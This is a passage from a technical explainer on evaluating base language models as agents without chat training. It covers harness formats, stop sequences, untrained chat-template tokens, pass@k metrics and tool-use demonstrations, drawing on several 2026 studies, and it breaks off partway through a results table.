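# Running base language models as agents without chat training

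## What does an agent harness expect that a base model does not have?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers build it in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, on a very large collection of web pages, books and code until it predicts the next token of such text well. The result is a base model. Sampling from it one token at a time continues the preceding text in the same manner. It may follow a question with an answer or with four more questions, because many documents that contain one question contain a list of them.

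In post-training, developers train the base model further so that it follows instructions, takes turns in a conversation and uses tools. They often start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on examples of the desired output, and then use reinforcement learning, which makes the model's higher-scoring attempts more likely. The chatbots and coding assistants that people use are post-trained models.

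The line between base models and chat-trained models is less sharp than the names suggest. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe their own pretraining run, whose second stage already included question-and-answer and instruction-following data and whose third stage added text resembling the records of agents at work. They still treat every checkpoint of that run (a copy of the weights saved during training) as a base model.

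An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program, called a harness or, in many sources, a scaffold, prompts the model, carries out the actions that the model writes and returns the results. Most harnesses now assume a post-trained model, but early language-model agents in 2022 were base models with a few worked examples in the prompt. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), for example, used a frozen PaLM-540B. Chat training then became standard, and harness builders came to rely on it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents mainly with function calling, a tool interface that nearly all of the tested models supported natively.

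### Why test a base model at all?

Developers may want to test a base model as an agent partway through pretraining, to learn whether the current data are making it a better agent or which of two runs is worth the expense of post-training. They could briefly fine-tune each checkpoint and test the result, but Qin and colleagues object that this adds cost every time and changes the model being tested. Qin and colleagues prefer to test the base model directly, and wrote in 2026 that there was no established way to do this on complete agentic tasks.

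Safety is another reason to test base models as agents. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents software-engineering tasks as one measure of a model's ability to act autonomously, which the company tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. The framework calls for evaluations before, during and after training, and during pretraining only base checkpoints are available to test. Underestimating a checkpoint's ability is more dangerous here than overestimating it, because a checkpoint that scores zero when it cannot operate the harness may look harmless but still have most of the skill that post-training will bring out.

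### The agent loop

An episode, meaning one attempt at a task, runs as follows:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the task, a description of the available tools and the record of the episode so far.
2. The model generates text, usually some reasoning and then an action, such as a shell command or a search query.
3. The harness finds the action in this text and executes it.
4. The harness appends the result, called the observation, to the record.
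5. The cycle repeats until the model submits its work or the episode reaches a limit. Qin and colleagues allow 30 steps.

A trajectory is the full record of reasoning, actions and observations, and a rollout is an independent attempt at the task. Since the weights do not change during an episode, only text carries over from one step to the next. If a false observation enters the record, every later step builds on it.

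### What the loop takes for granted

Most harnesses open with a system prompt that states the agent's purpose, the tools it has, and the rules for its replies. Post-training teaches a model to treat this prompt as binding. A base model continues the prompt as it would any other document, and the most likely continuation may be a compliant reply, more rules, or a comment on the rules. Qin and colleagues note that base models are not explicitly trained to begin a prescribed workflow from a task instruction alone.

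The harness also wraps the conversation in a chat template, a fixed markup that labels each turn as system, user, assistant or tool, often with special tokens. Recent research setups depend on it. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), for example, formats a whole episode as one chat, with observations as user turns and actions as assistant turns. A base model may have seen this markup rarely or never in training, in which case the markers do little to help it predict who writes next.

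A harness also typically requires tool calls to follow one exact syntax, such as a JSON object (a common notation for structured data) with the tool's name and arguments. A base model may instead describe the action in prose, drop a bracket or name a tool that does not exist. Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, measured the effect of this mismatch by running eight base models through a chat-style harness, using the template and tool-call parser of each model's post-trained counterpart. On a test of multi-turn function calling, six of the eight solved nothing in 32 rollouts per task. All six solved some tasks with the same weights when given a plain-text prompt and a more lenient parser, so their zero scores were due to the interface. The other two, both from the Qwen3.5 family, already wrote tool calls that the chat-style parser could read, and one of them did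 worse with the plain-text prompt.

A post-trained model ends its turn with a special token, at which point the harness takes over. A base model has no such token. Oh and colleagues explain that, if nothing stops it, it keeps writing and eventually produces the environment's reply itself. After writing a command that runs the tests, for example, it may write plausible test output and then a next action based on that output, although no test has run. The problem predates agents. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) asked a model called Codex for single Python functions, and it would go on to write further functions or statements. They cut it off with stop sequences, which are strings that make the program halt generation when the model produces them.

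Finally, most harnesses rely on the model to decide when the task is done. Qin and colleagues saw some base models submit before changing any files and others repeat one action over and over. On software-repair tasks, the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base model explicitly submitted in 21% of its trajectories and the MiMo-V2.5 base model in 27%, compared with 52% and 89% for their post-trained versions. The base and post-trained models ran in different harnesses, so the gap is only a rough measure of what post-training adds.

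### Small errors over many steps

A model that gets the format right nine times out of ten sounds nearly good enough. Whether it is depends on the length of the episode. Suppose that every action must be valid, that each is valid with probability p, and that errors at different steps are independent. The chance of T valid actions in a row is then p multiplied by itself T times:

P(clean episode) = p^T

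If the harness can parse each step with independent probability p, a 30-step episode finishes without a parsing failure about 4% of the time at p = 0.90 and about 74% of the time at p = 0.99. More than half of all episodes have broken by the seventh step at 90%, and by around step 69 at 99%. Both rates are realistic. In the pretraining run of Qin and colleagues, the share of turns that the harness could parse rose from 88.8% for the first-stage checkpoint to 99.4% for the second.

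Real harnesses tolerate more errors than this, so the figures are an illustration, not a forecast. In *PEARL* (2026), an invalid action in a text-based household game brings a corrective message, and the episode continues. Qin and colleagues give a model one hint if it submits without an effective edit and one if it repeats itself. If a model with 90% validity can retry each failed step once, and the retry is as likely to be valid as the first try, the chance of getting through a step rises to 99% and the share of complete episodes rises from 4% to 74%.

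The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because a base model tends to continue the pattern in front of it. A malformed turn in the record probably makes another more likely, and a run of well-formed turns probably makes one less likely. If errors cluster, more episodes stay clean than the formula predicts from the average rate. In an extreme case, one episode in ten is garbled throughout and the rest are perfect, so average validity is still 90%, but 90% of episodes are also clean. A clean episode may still fail, since a valid command can be useless.

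### Counting successes

Generation involves random sampling, so the same model on the same task will succeed in one rollout and fail in another. Evaluators therefore run each task n times and count the successes, c. From these two numbers they estimate three quantities for each task, which they then average over all tasks:

- pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds: c / n
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
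- the chance that all k attempts succeed: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The second formula comes from Chen and colleagues. Of the C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n rollouts, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so subtracting their share from 1 gives the share with at least one success. Using the observed success rate c/n to compute 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives an estimate that is biased downwards, because it amounts to drawing rollouts with replacement, so one failed rollout can count several times.

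If a model solves a task in 4 of 8 rollouts, its pass@1 is 50%. There are 70 ways to choose 4 of the 8 rollouts, and only one contains all failures, so pass@4 is 69/70, or 98.6% (the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.5)^4 gives 93.8%). Only one contains all successes, so the chance that all four attempts succeed is 1/70, or 1.4%. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced this last measure, pass^k, for work such as customer service, where a system has to be right every time. The post-trained model GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of their retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

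Pass@k is useful only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt among the k, which is easy when tests exist and often hard when they do not. It also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since variety helps when only one attempt has to work.

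### The tests

Six benchmarks supply most of the evidence on base models as agents:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the code, and tests that it cannot see check that the fix works and that nothing else broke. Human reviewers screened the tasks for OpenAI.
- Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks for an agent at a command line. Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* lists software engineering, machine learning, security and data science among their fields, and Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the tasks for this version.
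- BrowseComp-Plus asks 830 hard research questions. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that every agent searches the same material.
- BFCL multi-turn is part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The agent serves a series of user requests by calling functions, and a checker compares the resulting state of the environment with a reference.
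- WebShop is a simulated online shop. *WebShop* (2022) stocked it with over 1.1 million real products, and the agent must find and buy one that matches a written instruction.
- ACEBench tests whether function calls are correct across everyday domains. *FAMA* (2026) puts it at 2,000 entries in English and Chinese, and *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) gives its three categories as Normal, Special and Agent.

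ACEBench is the least agentic of the six benchmarks as Oh and colleagues use it, because only 20 of their 770 tasks are multi-turn agentic ones. Their version of WebShop has 1,000 products, fewer than the original, and they count a purchase as a success only if it matches perfectly.

SWE-bench Verified needs a stronger warning. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its reviewers examined 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Every frontier model it probed could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. The flawed problems matter most for models that score near the top of the scale, which base models do not. The leaked solutions matter for base models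 too. Pretraining data often include public code, so a score that rises over a pretraining run may partly reflect growing exposure to these projects.

Even after post-training, a model's score also depends on the harness. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that the same OpenAI model scored up to 29.9 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the Terminus-2 harness than with Codex (the later product, not the 2021 model of that name). A larger budget per task closed the gap, which suggests that Terminus-2 had been running out of time.

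## How is an agent's episode written as a text for a base model to continue?

A base model only continues text, so a harness gets actions from it by writing the whole episode so far as one document that stops exactly where the next action belongs. If the document is convincing, the most likely continuation is that action. A record in this form is called a completion-formatted trajectory, after the completion interface of a model server, which takes a plain string and returns the text that follows. A chat interface instead takes a list of messages and wraps them in a chat template.

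With a completion interface, each step of the agent loop runs as follows:

1. The harness renders the task, the tools and the history so far as plain text.
2. It ends this text on an open header, meaning a heading with nothing under it yet.
3. The model generates until it produces a stop sequence, which the designer has chosen to coincide with the end of an action.
4. The harness parses the new text, finds the action and runs it.
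5. It appends the observation and a fresh header to the document, and calls the model again.

The open header replaces the instruction a chat model would receive. If a thought and a command have followed every earlier header of the same kind, the model will probably write them after this one too. The first step has no earlier headers, so the tool description has to establish the pattern alone unless the harness adds worked examples.

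### A short coding episode, call by call

Suppose that a file called stats.py contains a median function that gives wrong answers for lists of even length. The example is invented, but its markup follows the harness of Qin and colleagues. At the first call the model receives this text:

```text
  # Task
  median() in stats.py is wrong for lists of even length. Fix it.

  # Actions
  <bash> COMMAND </bash> runs a shell command.
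  <submit/> hands in the work.

  ## Thinking
```

It might continue:

```text
  I should read the function first.

  <bash>
  cat stats.py
  </bash>
```

The closing tag is a stop sequence, so generation halts there. The harness runs the command and appends the output, followed by a new header:

```text
  <observation>
  def median(xs):
      xs = sorted(xs)
      return xs[len(xs) // 2]
  </observation>

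  ## Thinking
```

At the second call the model receives all three blocks as one continuous text. The faulty line now stands in front of it, and a plausible continuation repairs that line and tries out the result:

```text
  An even-length list needs the mean of its two middle values.

  <bash>
  sed -i 's|return .*|return (xs[(len(xs)-1)//2] + xs[len(xs)//2]) / 2|' stats.py
  python -c "from stats import median; print(median([1, 2, 3, 4]))"
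  </bash>
```

The first command changes the file and prints nothing. The second prints 2.5, which the harness appends:

```text
  <observation>
  2.5
  </observation>

  ## Thinking
```

At the third call the model receives everything from the task description to this last header, and it may finish:

```text
  The result is correct, so the work is done.

  <submit/>
```

The harness recognises the submission and passes the changed project to the hidden tests.

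Only the tags and headers separate the model's lines from the harness's. The markup must stay consistent because the model will copy whatever pattern the record contains. Closing tags are easy to lose because many model servers leave the stop sequence out of the text they return. If a closing tag is the stop sequence and the harness does not put it back, the record fills with blocks that never close.

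The document also grows with every step. Qin and colleagues let the model generate up to 2,048 tokens per step and allow observations of up to 100,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, one observation of that length would take about 25,000 tokens, most of the context window of many small models.

### Markdown for thoughts, XML tags for actions

Two groups published harnesses for base models in October 2026. Qin and colleagues call theirs ASAP, for Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation. It consists of small patches to existing agent programs, such as the software-engineering programs SWE-agent and OpenHands. The patches replace the part of the program that exchanges text with the model and leave the task environment largely unchanged. ASAP uses no chat template or system prompt. Reasoning goes under headings in Markdown, the light markup used in many README files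 and forum posts. Actions and observations go between XML-style tags, as in the example. One completion call per step produces both the thought and the action.

ASAP also opens each record with a reference prefix, which is the first three steps of another model's trajectory on the same task. When the model gets stuck in certain ways, ASAP gives it a short hint.

An episode in ASAP ends when the model submits, reaches the step limit or falls into a loop of repeated actions. The harness evidently grades unsubmitted work too, because the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5 base models solved the task in 34% and 38% of their software-repair trajectories but explicitly submitted in only 21% and 27%. Their scores would have been much lower if only submitted work had counted.

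To choose the markup, Qin and colleagues ran four versions of the record on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three rollouts per task. The results, in per cent, were:

| Format of the record | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pass@1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3 | 13.0 | 14.7 | 30.0 |
| Markdown | 21.7 | 35.0 | 30.7 | 47.0 |
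| XML | 27.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Markdown and XML | 33.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 59.0 |

With the same weights, tasks and agent program, the Qwen model's pass@1 was over seven times higher with the mixture than with JSON. The choice of format also distorts comparisons between models. MiMo had a higher success rate than Qwen in all four formats, but the ratio was 3.4 with JSON and 1.3 with the mixture.

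The smaller differences are less reliable. With 100 tasks and three rollouts, a pass@1 of 30% or 40% has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on how strongly the rollouts of one task agree. The mixture beat pure XML by 6 points for one model and 4 for the other. Some of the error cancels because every format ran on the same tasks, and both models scored higher with the mixture, so it is a reasonable default, though the test does not establish that it beats XML in general. The test does show that JSON is a poor choice for such a record. The mixture's scores are identical to those that Qin and colleagues report for a three-step reference prefix, so the format test apparently included the prefix. If so, JSON did this badly even after the model had seen three well-formed steps.

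Qin and colleagues explain the result by arguing that their mixture resembles the structured text and shell logs common in pretraining data. Markdown leaves room for free reasoning, and the tags show exactly where an action begins and ends. The explanation is plausible, although they did not measure how often such text occurs in any model's training data.

Tags also avoid a problem with code fences, the usual way to set off a command in Markdown. A fence opens and closes with the same line of three backticks, so a program or model has to keep count to know which one it is looking at, whereas `<bash>` and `</bash>` are different strings. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) asked nine models to write Markdown documents containing code, many with one fenced block inside another. In 38.0% of the valid outputs of their main test, the content was right but the fences did not match up. When the outer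 block used tildes instead of backticks, the share of outputs with correct boundaries rose from 7.2% to 37.0%. The nesting was the same, so much of the trouble came from the shared symbol. These percentages do not carry over to base models, because Lee and Kang directly instructed their models to write documents rather than having them continue an agent's log.

Any stop sequence can occur inside legitimate content. If an agent has to write a file that contains the text `</bash>`, generation will stop there, leaving the file incomplete. A good stop sequence is therefore text the agent will almost never need to write. Three backticks are a worse choice than a tag because READMEs with code samples usually contain them.

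### Tools as Python signatures, calls as JSON

The second harness comes from Oh and colleagues. Their study, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compares base models with their post-trained versions. The harness is designed for tasks with many different tools, where the model has to pick a function and fill in its arguments. Benchmark programs send a list of messages and a list of tools. The harness converts both into plain text for the completion interface, then converts the model's text back into structured calls. The study uses the same harness for every base model and benchmark, with no demonstrations and no tuning for particular models.

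The prompt has five parts, in this order:

1. The benchmark's own system prompt.
2. The tool catalogue, in which each tool appears as a Python function signature with a short description of its parameters.
3. An instruction on how to call a tool: write a fenced block with the label "tool_call" that contains a JSON list of calls.
4. The conversation so far, under plain-text headings for the user, the assistant and the tool output.
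5. One more assistant heading, left open.

A flight-search tool, for instance, could appear in the catalogue as `def find_flights(origin: str, destination: str, max_stops: int = 1) -> dict`. A matching call would be `[{"name": "find_flights", "arguments": {"origin": "Oslo", "destination": "Rome"}}]`. Oh and colleagues mixed the two notations because, in preliminary experiments, base models worked best with tool definitions in Python but produced calls most reliably in JSON. To keep the two consistent, the harness uses the signature's parameter names as the argument keys in the JSON call.

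Mismatched names cause failures in practice. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes traces in which the model passed an argument called "date_of_birth" to a tool that required "dob", causing validation errors and retries. Fixing the bug raised accuracy on single-turn function calling from 74.65% to 76.98%.

The harness of Oh and colleagues uses three stop sequences to end the model's turn. Two are the headings for tool output and for the user, which cut the model off as soon as it starts to write either section. The third is a line break followed by three backticks, the fence that closes a tool call. Without this third sequence, most models still stop there, but a few occasionally repeat the same block until they run out of tokens.

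The third stop sequence, a line break followed by backticks, could match the fence that opens a tool call as well as the one that closes it. On BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, the Qwen3.5 base models often write a short sentence before the tool call, so the opening fence also follows a line break. The harness would then have ended the turn before the model wrote the call. For these models, Oh and colleagues required a second line break directly after the backticks. The opening fence doesn't match this longer sequence because the label "tool_call" follows its backticks.

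An episode ends when the model writes a reply without a tool-call block, and that reply counts as its final answer. This rule suits base models that never learned a command for finishing, because they only need to write ordinary prose. However, the episode also ends if the model describes its next action in prose without making the call. ASAP has the opposite weakness, because it requires an explicit submission that base models often fail to make.

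### What the plain-text interface changes

Oh and colleagues ran the eight base models and their post-trained counterparts through both the chat-style interface and the plain-text harness, with all other settings unchanged. The averages over the eight pairs, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Models | pass@1, chat-style | pass@1, plain text | pass@32, chat-style | pass@32, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
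| BFCL | base | 5.6 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 49.1 |
| BFCL | post-trained | 42.8 | 16.3 | 61.9 | 37.1 |
| WebShop | base | 6.3 | 9.7 | 39.5 | 49.2 |
| WebShop | post-trained | 27.2 | 18.3 | 51.8 | 48.2 |
| ACEBench | base | 44.2 | 42.6 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| ACEBench | post-trained | 76.2 | 53.3 | 87.4 | 84.4 |

The base models' 5.6% average on BFCL in the chat-style interface comes entirely from the two Qwen3.5 models. The other six scored zero there, and the plain-text harness raised their average pass@1 to 12.7% and their average pass@32 to 43.4%. Gemma-4-31B gained the most, going from zero to a pass@1 of 32.8% and a pass@32 of 86.5%. Qwen2.5-3B reached only 0.8% and 6.3%, perhaps because a model that small has little skill for a better interface to reveal.

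Switching from the chat-style interface to the plain-text harness lowered the Qwen3.5 4B base model's pass@1 on BFCL from 25.9% to 14.9%, but raised the 35B-A3B base model's from 18.9% to 33.8%. A tester who used only the chat-style interface would therefore conclude that the smaller model is the stronger agent.

Scores improved less on WebShop than on BFCL, and not at all on ACEBench. Most base models already had some success on WebShop and ACEBench in the chat-style interface, so the harness had less to fix. A WebShop action is a single short phrase that either searches for keywords or clicks a button. Some models did worse on WebShop despite the average gain, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which fell from 23.5% to 17.2%. ACEBench supplies its own system prompt for each category of task, and few of its tasks involve multi-turn interaction. The ablation changed the prompt and the parser together,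 so its results don't show how much of any gain came from better output and how much from more lenient parsing of the same output.

The plain-text harness mostly hurt post-trained models. Their average pass@1 fell on all three benchmarks, and the post-trained Gemma-4-31B dropped from 78.0% to 7.5% on BFCL. Post-training had taught it one particular protocol, which the harness removed. The base version scores 32.8% in the plain-text harness, so a comparison using only that harness would suggest that post-training destroyed most of the model's skill. Using only the chat-style interface would exaggerate the benefit of post-training, because the base version scores zero there and the post-trained version 78.0%.

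Oh and colleagues therefore use the harness for base models and the benchmark's default interface for post-trained ones, so that each model has an interface that suits it. This is a fair way to compare what each can do, but the difference between the two scores no longer isolates the effect of training, because the prompts and parsers also differ.

### Why JSON fails for an episode but works for a call

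JSON was by far the worst format for Qin and colleagues, while Oh and colleagues found it the most reliable notation for calls. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups used JSON for different parts of the text. In the JSON version of ASAP, the entire interaction has to be JSON, including the reasoning, the commands and their output. In the harness of Oh and colleagues, only the call is JSON, and it takes up a line or two inside a plain-text document.

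Much of the difference probably comes from escaping. Inside a JSON string, every quotation mark needs a backslash in front of it, every backslash has to be doubled, and every line break is written as `\n`. The test command from the example above would become `"python -c \"from stats import median; print(median([1, 2, 3, 4]))\""`, and a whole source file would become one long line. A base model has seen a great deal of code in its normal layout but presumably much less in this form, so it has to predict unfamiliar text while keeping the escaping correct.

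*QuoteBench* (2026) took replies that six post-trained models had written for 56 tasks and passed them through a JSON string, with and without escaping. When a standard library function escaped the text, every model kept its original score, which ranged from 44 to 56 tasks. Without escaping, the scores fell to between 8 and 22, and many of the strings were no longer valid JSON. An ordinary harness leaves escaping to the library, but in a whole-episode JSON record the base model has to escape every thought and command itself, character by character.

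Single calls are easier to format. The arguments on BFCL and WebShop are mostly short values such as names, numbers and search terms, which need little escaping. An error also affects only one call, and the rest of the record remains ordinary text. Even so, Oh and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature on BFCL from 0.7 to 0.4 because the harness parsed calls less reliably at 0.7.

Neither group tested JSON calls containing multi-line code in a plain-text record. That test would settle whether escaping is the main cause. If it is, base models should do well with JSON calls when the arguments are short and badly when they contain a patch. Until someone runs the test, tags are the safer choice for shell commands and file edits, because the harness can take the text between them exactly as written.

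### Tokens that the base model never learned

Running a base model with the chat template of its post-trained sibling avoids the need to build a new harness, but it can fail even when the model is capable of the task. Chat templates mark turns with special tokens, which are single entries in the model's vocabulary. Each entry has one vector that represents the token in the input and usually another that determines how likely the token is in the output. Training adjusts these vectors, so if a token never occurred in the pretraining data, its vectors carry no learned meaning.

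The extra special tokens in the base models of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, are untrained, according to PyTorch's documentation, which recommends the simpler base template for anyone who runs a base model without fine-tuning. According to *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a modified copy of the 8B base model, the original's vectors for the end-of-turn token and the two tokens around each speaker's name were all zeros.

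The consequences follow from how a model chooses its next token. It computes a score for each token i as the product of its internal state h and the token's output vector w_i, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

score_i = h · w_i

If w_i is zero, the score is zero whatever h is, so the model cannot make the end-of-turn token more likely at the end of a turn than in the middle of a word. On the input side, a zero vector carries no information about the boundary between two speakers. The modified copy replaces each zero vector with the average over all the other tokens. This removes a numerical problem in later fine-tuning, but the average does not encode what the token is for.

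Base models have one useful special token, which marks the end of a document. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation lists this end-of-text token as one that only the base models generate. An agent's whole episode is a single document, so a base model may produce the token when the record looks finished, but it will not produce it merely because a tool has to run.

Newer base models have often had some exposure to chat templates. Qwen trained the control tokens of its chat template in Qwen3.5-9B-Base so that developers could fine-tune the model efficiently with that template. Qwen describes the model as "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as pretraining and post-training, so its exact training history is unclear. Some exposure to the template would help explain why the Qwen3.5 base models that Oh and colleagues tested wrote native tool calls without any help.

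Other developers now also teach tool formats before post-training. *K2-Horizon* describes a mid-training stage, a late phase of pretraining on selected data, that combined three notations for tool definitions with three for tool calls. Half of the calls were in XML. A checkpoint from such a run would probably produce XML calls more reliably because it was trained on many of them, so a ranking of formats from one family of base models may not hold for the next. Briefly testing several formats on the checkpoint being used is safer than relying on any published ranking.

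### Stop settings that turn a score into a floor

However well a model has been trained to write an end-of-turn token, the server stops there only if the token is on its list of stop tokens. Servers usually take this list from a configuration file that comes with the weights. According to msr-spare's *msr-agentic-ptb-opus-max*, Qwen3.5-9B-Base has no such file. The model can write the end-of-turn token from its own chat template, but the server doesn't stop there, and the model goes on to generate the user's reply.

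The fault can spread to models that developers build from the base model. In an experiment called AgentPTB, AI coding agents had 100 hours each to post-train Qwen3.5-9B-Base. According to agentic-ptb, the public index of the resulting checkpoints, those without the correct stop token run past the end of their turn and overflow the context window, so their score is "a floor, not a measurement". A model may have solved a task and still fail because it did not stop. None of the 59 checkpoints from the Grok 4.6 run had the correct stop token, compared with 39 of the 57 from one of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Comparing the two groups' scores would therefore partly measure how the agents packaged their files.

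The fault lies outside the weights, so it is easy to repair once noticed. In AgentPTB's checkpoint *kimi.h015.rl_sharedterm.step_20*, the publishers corrected the list of stop tokens on 28 August 2026. A tester can find the problem by checking whether a few raw outputs continue past the end of the turn. A completion-formatted harness mostly avoids it because the harness itself passes the stop sequences to the server as ordinary strings.

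Even with the stop token fixed, the chat-style interface was not a good test of the base model. According to msr-spare, Qwen3.5-9B-Base with this fix solved 4.4% of 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks in a standard harness. A plugin that corrected the working directory and added a short prompt on how to proceed raised this to 27.6% on the same tasks, without changing the model's weights.

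## What do demonstrations of tool use add, and what do they give away?

A demonstration is a worked example of tool use in the prompt. It gives a base model a pattern to continue from the first step, before the episode has produced one. *APTBench* (2025), a benchmark of static questions built from agents' trajectories, uses three worked examples in most of its prompts so that evaluators can extract the answers reliably.

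Besides setting the format, the examples show which tools exist, what arguments they take and what their output looks like. The examples probably also affect how competently the model acts. Public code and forum posts contain plenty of confused debugging, and a model that continues such text may produce more of it. After two episodes that end in success, a competent third episode is a more likely continuation.

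Work on base models provides some evidence for the effect on format. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) measured how well base models predict the actions of stronger coding agents. Their measure tracked post-trained skill better when they left tool-call markup out of the score, especially on SWE-bench Verified, where the step that solves the task often comes early. They suspect that a base model has seen too few formatted calls by then to predict the markup well.

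Demonstrations can also show how an environment behaves, which a description of the format would not cover. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a date field on a web page, which may accept typed text or require clicks through a calendar. An agent cannot know which in advance. Murty and colleagues let an agent explore each site, turned its explorations into synthetic demonstrations and retrieved the relevant ones for each new task. The average score on ten difficult web tasks rose from 46.8 to 61.0, and execution failures fell by a factor of up to 13.

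### ReAct, the starting point in 2022

Most agent prompts of this kind derive from *ReAct*, in which Yao and colleagues had the frozen PaLM-540B model write thoughts as well as actions. They expanded the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, with L the set of all texts. An action from A changes or queries the environment and returns an observation. A thought from L doesn't affect the environment or return an observation, but it stays in the context and can guide later steps. The prompt contained one to six hand-written trajectories of thoughts, actions and observations, depending on the task, followed by the new task.

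In one example, the question is about the elevation of the area that the eastern part of a Colorado mountain-building event extends into. The first action searches Wikipedia for the event, and the second looks up "eastern sector" on the page, which shows that the area is the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns an ambiguous entry, so the next action searches for the full title of the United States region, and the last one submits the answer. The example shows a model the three available commands and a way to recover from a bad search.

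The main results, in per cent, were:

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Thoughts and actions | Actions only | Trained systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia passages) | 6 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 67.5 |
| ALFWorld (a text-based household game) | 2 | 57 on average, 71 at best | 45 at best | 37 at best |
| WebShop | 1 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 29.1 |

These scores are too old to show what a current base model can do, but they showed that a few examples could replace a great deal of training. The trained system on ALFWorld had learned from 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task. On HotpotQA, however, the tools did not help by themselves, because PaLM-540B scored 29.4% when it reasoned step by step without them.

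The choice and order of demonstrations can greatly affect an agent's score. For ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues annotated three trajectories per task type and tried all six ordered pairs of them as prompts. With the same model and the same 134 games, the score ranged from 48% to 71%. The 71% comes from the best prompt, picked after the results were in, so the average of 57% is the fairer figure.

Adding more examples did not improve the HotpotQA score. Model size mattered more. With the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods tested, but fine-tuning the models on 3,000 trajectories made it the best.

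### Whole episodes, snippets and prefixes

ReAct's examples are complete solved episodes of other tasks. They show a model everything from the first action to the submission, and they take up the most room. Because the harness resends the whole prompt at every step, an example of L tokens adds L × T input tokens to an episode of T steps. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) report that each example trajectory added around 100,000 tokens per task on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated phone and shopping apps. Their agents took 12 to 15 steps with examples of this kind, so one trajectory must have filled roughly 7,000 to 8,000 tokens of the context window.

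A server can cache the unchanged start of the prompt and save much of the computation, but the example still takes up space in the context window. This matters for early checkpoints, which may have been trained only on short contexts. The first two stages of Qin and colleagues' pretraining run used contexts of 8,000 tokens, which one AppWorld trajectory would nearly fill.

Retrieving short snippets at each step takes less computation. Gupta and colleagues compared the agent's latest thought with the thoughts in stored trajectories. They added up to two matching steps, each with the step that followed it, to the end of the prompt for a single call. This took almost no extra computation and generally improved results, but it didn't help when combined with their best method for selecting whole trajectories. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM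 Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, retrieved six to ten examples per decision from a store of the agent's own successes. As the agent worked through 3,500 training tasks, its success rate on new ALFWorld games rose from 73% to 89%. Some stored successes made the agent perform worse because they contained bad decisions that happened not to matter the first time.

All three studies of retrieved examples used post-trained models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for AppWorld, GPT-4o-mini for ALFWorld, and an instruction-tuned PaLM-2 for *BAGEL*), so their numbers do not carry over directly to base models. Examples mainly teach a post-trained model about the task and the environment, whereas a base model also has to learn the format from them. Snippets may confuse a base model. A harness can instruct a chat model to treat a snippet as an example, but a base model continues the whole prompt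 as one document, where a step from another task just before the open header looks like part of the current episode.

The third kind of demonstration is a reference prefix like ASAP's, taken from another model's attempt at the same task, which the base model then continues. The prefix is fairly short. Qin and colleagues cut each observation in it to 3,000 characters, so the observations in a three-step prefix take up at most about 2,250 tokens, plus some more for the thoughts and commands. Producing the prefixes takes more resources than using them, because somebody must first run a capable agent on every task in the benchmark.

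### What three steps on the same task are worth

For ASAP, Qin and colleagues collected trajectories from three post-trained models: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. They picked one at random for each task and gave its first three steps to every base model they tested. To see how much this helped, they varied the length of the prefix on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three rollouts per task. They also had another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, write a second set of three-step prefixes. The results, in per cent, were:

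| Prefix | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pass@1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| 1 step | 27.7 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 53.0 |
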